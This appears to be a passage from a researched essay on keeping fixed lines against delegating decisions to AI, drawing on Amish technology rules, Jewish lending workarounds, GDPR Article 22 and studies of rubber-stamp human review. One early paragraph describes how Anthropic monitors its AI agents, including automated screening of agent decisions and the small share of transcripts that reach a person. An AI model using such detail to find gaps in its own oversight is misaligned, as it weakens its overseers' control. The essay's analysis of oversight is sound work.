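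Anthropic's argument about rivals has merit, but every leading developer could make it, and if they all do, none of them will stop. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without regulators. The argument is also convenient for a company with strong commercial reasons to continue. That does not make it wrong, but it is a good reason to want someone outside the company to judge when it applies.

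### How much of its own research Anthropic delegates

Competition also affects how AI companies do their own work. In September 2026 Anthropic published estimates of how much of its research and development it had handed to Claude. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) gives the estimate for work that Claude leads as 26%. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), from a Chinese technology news outlet, adds that the figure was for August and had been below 1% in February. On Anthropic's scale, AI leads a task when it does most of the work from general instructions and a person only supervises. Claude was at least an active collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of the measured work entirely by itself.

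Anthropic based these figures on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, which it grouped into categories. Claude investigated how people and AI systems carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator rated how automated it was. Claude is not an independent judge of how much Anthropic relies on it, and small changes in how the evaluator interpreted "leads" could change the total considerably. But if the method stayed the same, generous ratings alone would not easily explain an increase from under 1% to 26% in six months.

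People look at only a small part of what the AI agents do. IT之家 reports that an automated system checked more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about 0.002% of them. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer review, and around 50 of these go to a person.

No fixed line applied when Anthropic delegated this work, but the speed of the change matters to anyone who wants to draw one. If a legislature took two years to pass a limit on AI-led research, the company would have changed greatly since the legislature first investigated it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that the figures would probably shift if developers coordinated to slow down, as the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed.

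### Binding every rival at once

If each company is afraid to stop alone, the obvious remedy is a limit that applies to all of them. Anthropic supports this in principle, and The Decoder reports that it wants the world to be able to verifiably slow or pause the most advanced AI development. Such a limit would protect companies that hold back from losing out to rivals, as Sunday closing laws protected Christian shopkeepers. But it would also increase the reward for cheating, because a company that secretly carried on would face no competition, so inspectors would need to be able to detect violations.

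#### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

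The G20 is a sensible place to start because its members include the United States, China and the European Union, so an agreement there could cover most of the important rivals. But it works by consensus and has no inspectors, court or power to impose fines. To make the compact enforceable, members would have to write it into their own laws and accept some penalty for breaking it. They would also have to define human control, because if a signature were enough, the council's panel could approve 598 of 600 machine drafts and still comply.

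Disclosure and independent checks may be the most useful parts. A company that promises to hold back only while others do needs a way to know whether they are. Anthropic says it plans to bring in outside evaluators from several organisations and give them access similar to what its own risk staff have. If every developer had to do this, each would have better grounds for trusting the rest. The evaluators would need the right to publish what they found, and rival governments would have to believe them.

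#### The American bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. According to a November article in *Reason*, the bill would outlaw both AI that far exceeds human abilities and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law.

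An American statute could have investigators, courts and serious penalties, all of which the compact lacks. A company that expected to make hundreds of billions of dollars would treat a fixed fine as a cost of doing business, so to deter it, the penalties would have to grow with the gain or fall on executives personally. The definition of a precursor matters just as much. If it is too broad, it will ban useful products and lose support, and *Reason* objects that the bill would criminalise today's AI. If it is too narrow, developers will design systems that fall just outside it, much as embryo models fall outside the 14-day rule.

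The law would also apply only within the United States. American companies would hold back while foreign ones continued, which is the situation Kulveit and colleagues warn about. Congress could restrict exports of advanced chips to slow foreign developers, but a lasting ban would need other countries, above all China, to adopt something similar and let outsiders verify compliance. Verification would be easier because the large data centres used to train the most capable models are hard to hide, though it is much harder to observe what happens inside them.

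Casar has also called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. That would be close to a fixed line on delegation, since it would reserve a particular kind of work for people. Legislators would have to define how much of the research an AI system may legally do, and inspectors would have to measure it. Anthropic's published estimate of its own position currently relies on Claude's ratings of its own work.

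## Why some communities keep costly rules

In the model of when a fixed line is worth crossing, *L* stood for the value an actor places on the rule itself. The model took that value as given, but some groups keep it high for generations under rules that demand a great deal of their members. The American economist Laurence Iannaccone proposed that the demands themselves help, because they drive away people who would take more from the group than they give, so those who stay get more out of belonging.

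### The strict-church theory

Iannaccone (1992), in *Sacrifice and stigma*, treats a religion as a club whose members produce its benefits for one another. A service is better for everyone when the whole congregation sings, and a community is safer when neighbours help after a fire. Such clubs attract free-riders, who enjoy the singing and accept the help but contribute little. Because a congregation cannot easily measure commitment, it instead demands behaviour it can see, such as wearing odd clothes or refusing alcohol.

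Suppose a congregation has 100 members, of whom 60 give it ten hours a month and 40 give it two. The average is 6.8 hours, and each member gets one point of benefit for every hour of that average. The congregation then requires plain dress every day. The rule takes two points from each committed member, since they spend most of their time together, and twelve from each of the others, because they work and socialise among outsiders. The 40 leave, and the average rises to ten hours. Each remaining member now gets a net eight points, up from 6.8. Nobody who left would benefit from coming back, because they would gain at most ten points and lose twelve. But if plain dress took more than 3.2 points from each committed member, they would have been better off without the rule, even with the 40 free-riders.

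By accepting the sacrifice the rule requires, the people who stay also show one another that they can be trusted. The rule makes outside pursuits harder, which leaves them more time for the group. In a 1994 article that Everyday Sociology Blog's *Strict vs. Lax Churches* (2008) quotes, Iannaccone wrote that under strict rules "the seductive middle-ground is eliminated". On this theory, a congregation would learn little about its members' commitment from a Sabbath that required no sacrifice.

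A town council cannot strengthen its ban on machine-decided housing appeals by selecting for committed residents, because people can live in the town without accepting the ban and the council cannot expel those who dislike it. Some applicants wait longer or get a wrong ruling because of the ban, and they do not gain more committed neighbours in return.

Even in a church, a rule that screens well today may stop working when technology gives members new options outside the group. Econlib's *Religious Fundamentalism and the Art of Motorcycle Club Maintenance* describes a hypothetical motorcycle club whose members must wear jackets caked in dung. No bank would hire them as tellers, so they have little to do except take part in the club. Once they can earn money from home by telephone, the jacket no longer keeps them from outside work, and the club needs a harsher rule.

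Bet On It's *The Debate* objects that Iannaccone's theory is about group membership, applies equally to fraternities and chess clubs, and ignores what religions teach. If sacrifice alone makes a group durable, a secular association could protect its rule about AI by making membership demanding. Most secular associations could not do this if sacrifice only helps people who already share a belief.

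### The evidence from communes

In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Sosis and Bressler (2003) tested the theory on 83 nineteenth-century American communes. Communes are a good test because their members work in common, so a commune that cannot stop people from shirking will fail. They recorded the constraints and rituals that each commune imposed, such as giving up alcohol or following a dress code, and compared these with how long it lasted. Communes that demanded more survived longer if they were religious, but not if they were secular.

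A possible reason is that secular communes promise benefits that members can check. The sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge argued that members of a religious commune expect their main reward after death, so a bad year does not disprove the promise. Members of a secular commune expect a better life now, and may leave if life outside looks better. A legal line against delegation is closer to the secular case. Every year, voters can compare their town's slow appeals with a neighboring town's quick ones, but the human influence they are protecting is much harder to see.

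The study cannot establish that strict requirements kept the religious communes going. Communes whose members already got on well could probably ask more of them, and those that lasted had more time to add rules. A commune that broke up after 18 months may also have left few records of its rules. Nobody assigned requirements at random, and 83 communes is a small sample once divided into two groups.

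Later evidence that religion helps communes survive is weaker. Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, checked which of 454 American communes listed in a 1995 directory were still active in 2000. About 86% of the religious ones had survived, compared with 78% of the others. But when they accounted for size, land ownership, age and several other characteristics, religion made no statistically significant difference. Nor did charging a fee to join or making members share their income, both of which should discourage free-riders. Communes were more likely to survive if they were larger, older or owned their land.

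Bader and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that religion has no simple, direct effect on survival and that almost all earlier researchers got this wrong. Missing data reduced the adjusted analysis to 233 communes, and the estimated odds of survival were still almost 50% higher for religious communes, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Adjusting for age may also hide some of religion's influence, if religion is part of the reason some communes grew old. A one-time joining fee also differs from an ongoing restriction such as a ban on alcohol. The directory also left out monasteries and the colonies of the Hutterites, a strict Protestant group that shares its property.

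Shared belief plausibly helps a group keep costly rules, but the evidence is far from conclusive. There is less reason to think that a secular rule will last just because it is costly. A profession may be the most promising secular case, because it can set demanding entry requirements and expel members. Doctors, for example, could forbid one another to sign diagnoses they had not made themselves. But they would still have to compete with clinics that employed no doctors, unless the law gave them a monopoly.

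### How the Amish decide about a technology

The Amish, whose church began in Switzerland in 1693, restrict technology through mostly unwritten rules called the *Ordnung*, German for "order". Each district of 20 to 40 households has its own *Ordnung*. According to *Regulations*, by the Young Center, a research centre at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania, the Old Order Amish forbid members to own cars, televisions or personal computers, or to take electricity from public power lines.

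Members review the *Ordnung* twice a year, before communion, and all the adults in a district must agree on it. *Religion and the Family* (Choy 2016), an economic study of the Amish, notes that the bishop has more power than other members because he sets the agenda. He can refuse to consider a technology at all, though Amish America's *What is the Amish Ordnung?* says that members who feel strongly can put considerable pressure on him. When people disagree about what the unwritten rules require, the bishop, ministers and deacon decide together. Amish America's *How do Amish review the unwritten Ordnung?* cites the observation that relying on memory for the rules favours older people.

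In an account on the website Peaceful Societies, an Amish minister explains that council meetings are held to find out how inventions "will affect us as a people, as a community". Members can agree that a car is faster than a buggy, because they are deciding what cars would do to a community whose people live close together and rely on one another. A performance-contingent rule is based on how well the AI does a task, and the accuracy test for housing appeals left out this kind of effect on a community. Once a district decides, it usually sets a flat rule so that members do not have to reopen the matter each time they want a lift to town.

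A district can take years to decide whether to accept a technology. Leaders may allow it temporarily, or wait to see how it affects a neighbouring district. This gives them evidence they would not have if they banned it in advance, but a trial also lets members become dependent on the technology before anyone has approved it.

Many of the rules separate use from ownership. An Amish person may ride in a car but not own or drive one, and may use a computer at a non-Amish workplace but not keep one at home. Someone who has to arrange a lift will probably travel less than someone who owns a car. A council could do something similar by letting its officers put legal questions to an AI system at another office but not keep one in their own. This would limit routine reliance only as long as using the other office's system remained inconvenient.

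The Amish also redesign devices. Ems's *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over* describes a settlement where about 100 building crews left for work each day and needed a telephone. Ministers feared that private text messages would make affairs easier and that smartphones would bring in pornography. The settlement developed the "black-box phone", a landline telephone that connects to the mobile network and draws power from a vehicle's cigarette lighter. It is awkward to carry and cannot send texts or reach the internet. The crew shares it, so others can hear each call.

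Some districts reject such compromises. Allen Hoover, a Mennonite from a related horse-and-buggy group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he sells about 400 "plain computers" a year. They handle documents and accounts but have no internet connection. Buyers queued for them at first, but some communities banned them because they were too close to ordinary computers.

#### When members break the rules

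If a member acquires a forbidden device, church leaders visit and ask him to put it away. If he keeps refusing, the bishop may excommunicate him, and the other members then shun him. They must not eat with him or accept gifts from him, but they can still give him things. Temporary shunning lasts two to six weeks. A permanently shunned member can still return by confessing before the congregation.

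In practice, leaders tolerate a good deal of rule-breaking. Ems repeatedly met people who owned mobile phones although their church forbade it, and one minister used a smartphone and had a Facebook account. Ems sees these members as adapting tools to their work after discussion with family and church, not as exploiting loopholes. But the rule could also be slowly weakening. To tell the difference, an observer would have to know whether members still limited their phone use.

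AI is harder to control with rules about devices, because a ban on screens and internet connections does not stop someone from asking an AI for advice over an ordinary telephone. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* describes how Lewis Wengerd, whose church bans smartphones, called ChatGPT from a flip phone to research an excavating machine. ponder's *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* links to a May 2026 report by the journalist Erik German that some Amish groups in Holmes County, Ohio, have taken up ChatGPT enthusiastically. To prevent delegation, a district would need a rule about whose advice members may follow, which is much harder to check than whether there is a computer in the house.

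### Why most Amish children stay

The Amish population of North America reached about 421,200 in June 2026, according to the Young Center's *Amish Population Profile 2026*. It has grown by 32% since 2017 and doubles roughly every 20 years. Few outsiders join, so the growth comes from Amish families, which have five or more children on average. At least 85% of those children join the church as young adults.

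These figures fit the strict-church theory, but Choy offers a different explanation, in which the rules help parents get care from their children. Amish children leave school by 14, and as adults they cannot use many productive technologies, so they earn less and spend more time caring for their parents. Parents would like to make inheritance depend on that care, but they love their children too much to disinherit them for neglect. The church cannot observe how well a son looks after his mother, but it can observe whether he has left, and it presses parents to disinherit children who leave.

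In a simplified version of the model, a child stays if

*B* + *S* > *W*

*B* is the inheritance he would forfeit by leaving, *S* is the harm that shunning would do him, and *W* is the extra income he could earn outside. Suppose that leaving would bring him $200,000 more over his lifetime and cost him an inheritance of $150,000. He would leave if only the money mattered. But if he would also give up $60,000 to avoid being shunned, he stays, because his losses from leaving would total $210,000. Shunning therefore matters most in families with too little property for the inheritance alone to keep a child from leaving.

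Choy uses a directory of nearly all the Amish in Holmes County, along with sociologists' accounts, to argue that this conflict between parents and children is real. The theory probably understates faith, and it allows that a religious group can serve families and the wider congregation at once. But it is a good reason not to treat 85% retention as 85% approval. Some people may stay because they believe in the rules, and others because their schooling ended at 14 and left them few good jobs outside the community. Strict rules also don't guarantee growth. The Amish who remained in Europe dwindled, and their last congregation disbanded in 1937.

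### A protected community inside someone else's economy

The Amish way of life depends on legal exemptions granted by courts and legislatures that the Amish do not control. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court exempted them from laws that would have kept their children in school longer. They are also exempt from Social Security and compulsory health insurance, and EBSCO's *Amish Culture* lists an exemption from military service if there is a draft. In return, they look after their own members through alms funds and interest-free loans.

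The Amish also depend on outside customers. Large families and rising land prices have pushed many Amish out of farming, and Peaceful Societies (2017) reports that young people from the Lancaster area of Pennsylvania have had to move away or find work in nearby towns. Many now build houses, make furniture or work for non-Amish employers. Ems met a furniture maker whose business was at risk because his customers had moved their ordering online. He had to adapt to them, and he did so without breaking his rule against the internet by using a service that turns emails into faxes.

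The *Ordnung* increases this dependence by forbidding members to run for political office or sue in court. It also discourages them from joining public organisations, though some serve in volunteer fire companies. The Amish thus have much influence over life in their own districts but very little over the country around them. They make up about one in 900 people in the United States and Canada. If they kept doubling every 20 years and the rest of the population stayed the same size, they would reach a tenth of today's total population in about 130 years.

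So a community can keep its rule, hold on to its children and grow quickly without protecting human influence in the sense that concerns Kulveit and colleagues. If AI systems came to run most of the surrounding economy, AI-run firms could outbid Amish farmers for land and undersell Amish carpenters. A government that no longer needed its citizens' work or taxes might leave the exemptions in place, but the Amish could not force it to.

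### Refusal as an example to others

Some writers think such communities matter to outsiders. The Berkman Klein Center's *The Amish approach to AI* (2024) presents an essay in which the scholar Ethan Zuckerman calls for an "Amish-inspired conversation" about what people want AI to do for them and whether the changes are worth the drawbacks. Ems also thinks outsiders could learn from the Amish habit of deciding together about a technology, but does not recommend copying Amish life as a whole, citing its limited schooling and medicine, its strict gender roles and the harm that shunning can do.

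The Amish are the strongest evidence for this view. More than 400,000 people live without cars of their own, which counts against the claim that nobody can refuse a useful technology. Hoover's computers and the black-box phone also show that a small group can get products made to suit its rules, which a lone objector could not. And if Sienicki and Sienicki are right that lost authority becomes permanent only when realistic ways of restoring it disappear, a population that still knows another way to live is valuable.

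The value of keeping a costly rule depends on which skills it preserves. The Amish still know how to farm with horses and run a workshop without mains electricity, but they don't train people to read breast scans or decide housing appeals. Hospitals and councils would have to maintain those skills themselves, and pay to do so while their rivals saved money by delegating to AI.

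## How a line can survive on paper and fail in practice

The Amish furniture maker who receives his orders as faxes obeys his church's rule against the internet while selling to customers who use it. He may also be respecting the rule's purpose, since he has no screen in his workshop. But people can also obey a rule's wording while doing most of what it was meant to prevent. With a fixed line on delegation, this can happen in two ways: lawyers may find a workaround that satisfies the text, or an institution may employ a human reviewer who approves whatever the machine proposes. Jewish law on lending contains two much-debated examples of the first, and the second has been tested mainly under European data protection law.

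### The prozbul

Deuteronomy requires creditors to cancel their loans to fellow Israelites every seventh year, the sabbatical year. It also warns them not to refuse a poor neighbour a loan because that year is near, but according to the Mishnah, people refused anyway.

Suppose a farmer asks for 100 silver coins in the sixth year and promises to repay them during the seventh. The Torah forbids interest, so the lender can at best get his 100 coins back. If there is an even chance that the farmer will not repay before the seventh-year cancellation of debts, the lender expects to lose 50 coins. Without the cancellation, perhaps one borrower in ten would default, and a generous neighbour might accept an expected loss of ten coins. Farmers also needed loans most at this time, because the Torah requires fields to lie fallow in the seventh year.

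Hillel the Elder introduced a document called the prozbul, in which a lender declared before judges that he was entrusting to them the debts he was owed and could collect whenever he wished. The sabbatical year cancelled debts between private people but not debts held by a court, so the lender could still demand repayment. This let farmers get loans while the text of Deuteronomy, which requires the cancellation, stayed the same.

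The rabbis restricted the device by requiring the borrower to own some land. This requirement became a formality, because the lender could give a landless borrower a little, and the Talmud accepts a plot big enough for one cabbage stalk.

The Talmud asks how Hillel could set aside a law of the Torah, and offers two answers. The first is that the biblical cancellation of debts no longer applied in his day, so he was changing only a rabbinic rule. The second is that a Jewish court can declare property ownerless and give it to someone else, so it can take from the borrower money that the sabbatical year would have let him keep. Samuel, a Babylonian sage of the third century CE, called the prozbul an arrogance of the judges and said he would abolish it if he could. Rav Nahman, a later sage, wanted to strengthen it so that courts would treat every lender as having written one.

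Samuel had a good case. A farmer who could not repay in the seventh year should have begun the eighth owing nothing, but under a prozbul he still owes 100 coins. The lender also decides whether to write the document, so the person the rule restrains can exempt himself. The Maccabees' permission to fight on the Sabbath was safer in this respect because only an enemy's attack could trigger it.

Hillel's defenders can answer that a promise to cancel debts doesn't help a farmer who can't get a loan. The Mishnah describes the prozbul as a measure for the good order of society. The biblical law was meant both to help poor people borrow and to free them from old debts. Once lenders held back, it could not do both, and Hillel gave up the second aim to keep the first. That was probably the better choice if lenders had really stopped lending, although the evidence that they had comes from the rabbis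 who upheld the prozbul.

Many observant Jews still sign a prozbul around each sabbatical year, most recently in 2021–22. Some then make a small loan that it doesn't cover, so that they have a debt to cancel. The commandment to cancel debts survives as a reminder, but it rarely frees anyone from a serious debt.

### Interest recast as profit

The ban on interest between Jews created a similar difficulty for merchants, who could not raise capital if investors earned nothing. Around 1600, rabbis in Poland developed the standard solution, the *heter iska* ("permission for a business venture"). It turns a loan into an investment in which one side supplies the money, the other manages it, and both share the profits and losses.

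Suppose an investor gives a baker 100,000 shekels for a year under an agreement to split whatever the baker earns with it. The baker may pay a fixed 5,000 shekels instead of accounting for his profits. If he says he earned less, he must swear a solemn oath, and if he says he lost money, he must produce witnesses. Nearly every baker will pay the 5,000, so the investment behaves like a loan at 5%. Israeli banks have general agreements of this kind covering their dealings with customers. Secular courts in Israel and New York have tended to treat such arrangements as ordinary loans.

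Critics can reasonably object that the borrower pays the same amount on the same date as he would under a loan, which is exactly what the ban was supposed to protect him from. Defenders can reply that the ban was aimed at lenders who profit from a neighbour's need, whereas a merchant borrows to make money. They can add that the agreement still shifts some risk, since the investor shares the loss if the bakery burns down and witnesses confirm it. This defence is much weaker when a bank uses the same document for a family's overdraft.

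Christian and Muslim traders used a cruder device, the mohatra contract. A lender sold the borrower a roll of cloth for 110 coins, payable in a year, and immediately bought it back for 100 in cash. The borrower left with 100 coins and a debt of 110. The Vatican condemned the practice in 1679.

One way to judge such devices is to count how often the formality changes the outcome. The mohatra sale never does, because the borrower owes 110 coins whatever happens to the cloth. The *heter iska* occasionally does, when a venture fails and the borrower can prove it. The prozbul had a large effect at first, because it led to loans that nobody would otherwise have made. The same count is useful when a law requires a human to review a machine's proposal before the final decision.

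### How one signature can avoid Article 22

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, contains the best-known legal limit on automated decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation gives the example of automatically refusing an online credit application. Article 22 makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The right does not depend on how accurate the machine is, so within its scope Article 22 works as a fixed line with exceptions.

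Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Suppose a bank's software rejects 1,000 loan applications a month. If the software sends the refusals itself, Article 22 applies. If an employee first opens a list and clicks "approve" 1,000 times, the bank can argue that a person made each decision. At five seconds a click, this takes less than an hour and a half a month, and the same 1,000 people are refused loans. European regulators reject the argument when the employee's role is a token one, but they first have to find out how the employee works.

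The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed part of the gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A woman, called OQ in the judgment, was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender a negative report on her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. It told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

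The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) rejected that argument. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a consumer's loan in almost all cases when the score was low. Since the score played a determining role, the CJEU held that producing it was a decision under Article 22. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, companies could circumvent the article by splitting the work. SCHUFA would escape because it only prepared the decision, and the bank could not explain the score because it did not know how it was calculated. The judges also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

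After this ruling, a bank employee's signature does not necessarily make the decision a human one, because the software's score may already count as the decision. If the same reasoning applied to the town's housing appeals, the machine's drafts would count as the decisions when the panel signs 598 out of 600.

That extension is uncertain, though, because the court was concerned with a gap that arises when one company calculates a score and another uses it. In the town, the council would both run the system and employ the panel. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, also notes that the judges relied on the German court's description of how lenders use scores. A bank could argue more strongly that the score was only advice if it could show that its staff often lend to people with low scores. SCHUFA can also keep scoring people if one of the three exceptions applies, and the German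 court still had to consider whether national law provided a valid one.

### Britain permits what it used to prohibit

Britain kept its own copy of the GDPR after leaving the European Union and has since replaced Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, organisations may generally take important decisions by machine alone if they tell the person affected about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this change, in force since 5 February 2026, as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The government called it a "more permissive framework", as quoted in the law firm Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making*.

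A narrower prohibition remains for decisions that use sensitive information, such as data about health, ethnicity or religion. An organisation needs either the person's explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a contract or law that calls for the decision. This would matter to the town because many housing appeals depend on an illness or disability. The council could automate an appeal about a miscounted bedroom fairly easily, but would have to meet one of these conditions to automate one about a wheelchair user.

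The Act is stricter in one respect than the text it replaced. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so a reviewer's signature alone should not be enough. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the phrase in March 2026. Under its *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should have the authority to alter the decision, understand the system's limitations and consider the relevant facts. The reviewer has to do this for every person before the decision takes effect, so spot checks do not qualify. Having designed the system does not count as meaningful involvement either. Organisations should also record what the reviewer did.

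Under the guidance, reviewers should have an actual impact on outcomes, but it sets no figure for how often they should change one. The minister in charge can also, with the approval of both Houses of Parliament, make regulations specifying what does and does not count as meaningful involvement. A future government could therefore make the test stricter, or declare that a quick approval is enough in certain cases, without amending the Act.

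The same section of the Act has a different definition for the intelligence services, which depends on whether people could intervene rather than on what they actually do. Their decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the result. If an officer could have intervened, the decision falls outside that definition, even if the officer never did.

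The new British rules allow automated decisions with safeguards, so an organisation gains less by pretending that a person is involved than it would under a ban, and may be more willing to admit what its software does. That would be useful, because present figures are hard to interpret. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, reports that only 1% of British businesses handling digital personal data said they used automated decision-making in 2024. It adds that many organisations label their systems "decision support" instead, and takes this as a sign that people are still involved, though the label could equally mean that people sign what the system produces.

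### Europe's Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed its own changes in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. One would widen the exception for contracts. On a strict reading of Article 22, a lender does not need to automate a decision that its staff could take, so the exception does not apply. Under the proposal, as Mondaq summarises it, a company could automate a decision necessary for a contract even if there were another way to take it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the wider redrafting of the article turned a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions.

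National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, resisted the redrafting. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* welcomed an early compromise text that dropped the weakening of Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, said the next version preserved the structure of a prohibition with limited exemptions. But that version also put the Commission's looser reading of "necessary" into a recital, a passage that guides courts in interpreting the law. In the May draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the recital states that a company may automate a decision even if a human could also make it.

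The prohibition would formally remain, but the contract exception would allow more automated decisions. A lender would no longer have to show that only a machine could make the decision. It might still have to explain why automation was necessary, and the draft gives courts little guidance on when automation is unnecessary. Customers would keep the right to obtain human intervention and contest the result.

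The official reasons openly include competition. The May draft begins with a promise of policies that "strengthen the Union's competitiveness and radically lighten the regulatory load". When governments settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), the Irish minister Thomas Byrne said the measures would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation". White quotes him in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* and reports that the European Parliament still had to agree its own position before the final negotiations could start.

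In Britain, the ICO's assessment cites a survey in which 34% of larger firms named regulatory compliance as a main barrier to adopting AI. It also reports that 91% of adults are concerned about computers taking important decisions without human input. These figures show that governments now count the economic cost of the line as a reason to move it, which is the pressure the model of competition predicts. But loosening Article 22 would not necessarily make either economy more productive, since unclear rules can deter firms as much as strict ones.

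### France's line for the courts

France's 1978 data protection law draws a firmer line for judges. No court ruling that involves assessing a person's behaviour may be based on automated processing meant to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. For decisions by officials and private companies, the law prohibited such processing only as the *sole* basis. Because the rule for courts omits that word, a judge who signs a sentence based on a computer's estimate of the defendant's character breaks the rule even if she reads the sentence carefully first.

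In 2018 France allowed public bodies to automate many more individual decisions, but it kept its ban on automated court rulings. It also barred public bodies from deciding administrative appeals solely by machine. A French town would therefore need a person to rule on housing appeals, but it would still have to work out what that person must do.

The bar on court rulings covers only assessments of personality, so a judge may still use software to search case law or estimate damages. It is also hard to enforce against a judge who looks at a risk score and then writes reasons that do not mention it. As with the 14-day limit on embryo research, the bar's long survival is weak evidence of its strength, because for most of that time few tools could assess a defendant well enough for a court to want to use them.

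### Whether reviewers can do the job

All these laws except the French bar on court rulings assume that a person who reviews a machine's proposal can catch its mistakes. Ben Green, an American researcher who studies government algorithms, tested that assumption against the evidence in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made by a machine alone, some require that officials remain free to overrule the machine, and others require human involvement to be meaningful.

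Green found that most research contradicts all three approaches. People tend to defer to automated advice even when it is wrong, and when they depart from it, they often do so in the wrong cases. Training and explanations have not reliably fixed this. Requiring "meaningful" involvement bars reviewers from approving advice automatically, but it does not enable them to tell when the advice is wrong.

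He also finds that the policies make officials feel safer buying a doubtful system, because a person will check it, and let suppliers blame that person when the system fails. A rule meant as a restraint can therefore be worse than one with no effect, because it can help an agency adopt a tool that it would otherwise have had to defend.

Two experiments published in 2025 support his first finding. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. At the University of Washington, Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose between job candidates with advice from a simulated AI system. Participants chose candidates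 of different races at equal rates when they had no advice or neutral advice. When the system strongly favoured one race, they followed its preference in up to 90% of cases.

Neither experiment involved real jobs or loans, and the participants had no colleague to consult and no applicant to face. An officer who will meet the family she turns down may check more carefully, but unlike the participants, she will also have a queue of other cases. Surveys that rely on firms' own accounts are more reassuring but less informative. In one that the ICO cites, 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and only 2% reported no oversight, but their answers don't show whether the checks ever change the outputs.

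Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm for a decision, it should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. For the town, this would mean testing the officers together with the system, on files where the right answer is known, before councillors vote.

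The proposal puts the burden in the right place, but it could easily become another formality. An agency that wants the system would write the justification, probably with the supplier's help, and few residents would read it. Approval would also go out of date quickly, since reviewers who are alert during a three-month trial may not still be alert in their third year.

### Telling real oversight from nominal oversight

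The most obvious sign of whether a line holds in practice is how often reviewers overrule the machine. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but did so in only 0.58% of cases. Clerks told researchers that they lacked time and feared having to justify a change to their superiors. Poland later abandoned the system.

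A low override rate can mean that oversight is nominal or that the system is excellent and leaves reviewers little to correct, so the rate has to be compared with the number of mistakes the system makes. Suppose the town's system drafts 600 rulings a year and gets 48 wrong, and three different panels review the same drafts.

| Panel | Drafts changed | Wrong drafts corrected | Right drafts spoiled | Wrong rulings issued |
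|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 | 0 | 46 |
| Second | 60 | 36 | 24 | 36 |
| Third | 60 | 20 | 40 | 68 |

The first panel catches two of 48 mistakes, so its review is nominal even though both of its changes were right. The second and third panels overrule the system equally often, but the second prevents twelve wrong rulings and the third adds twenty. The third panel's officers exercise real oversight in the sense that they control the outcome. Someone who wants only accurate rulings would remove them, while someone who wants people to keep authority over housing has to decide whether to accept twenty extra mistakes a year.

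To fill in such a table, the council needs to know which drafts were wrong, and it usually won't. It could plant some errors itself, as airports do when they project images of weapons onto X-rays of harmless luggage and record whether the screeners notice. The council could mix 30 invented appeals, each with a faulty draft, into the officers' work. Catching 27 would show that the officers are reading the files, while catching only three would show that their signatures are little protection against errors. The invented cases would delay real applicants by no more than the time it takes to read them.

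Time per case is easier to measure. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of a program that flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's account of its process. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so an average that low can rule out real review without anyone reopening the cases.

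Before it buys a system, a council can calculate whether officers will have time to review the drafts. If it sets aside 100 hours a year for 600 drafts, officers have ten minutes for each. If a file takes 40 minutes to read, they can't review the drafts properly, even if their job description gives them discretion. More time does not guarantee more thought, because an officer who knows that managers are timing her can leave the file open while she does something else. A review is harder to fake if she has to record her own view before she sees the draft.

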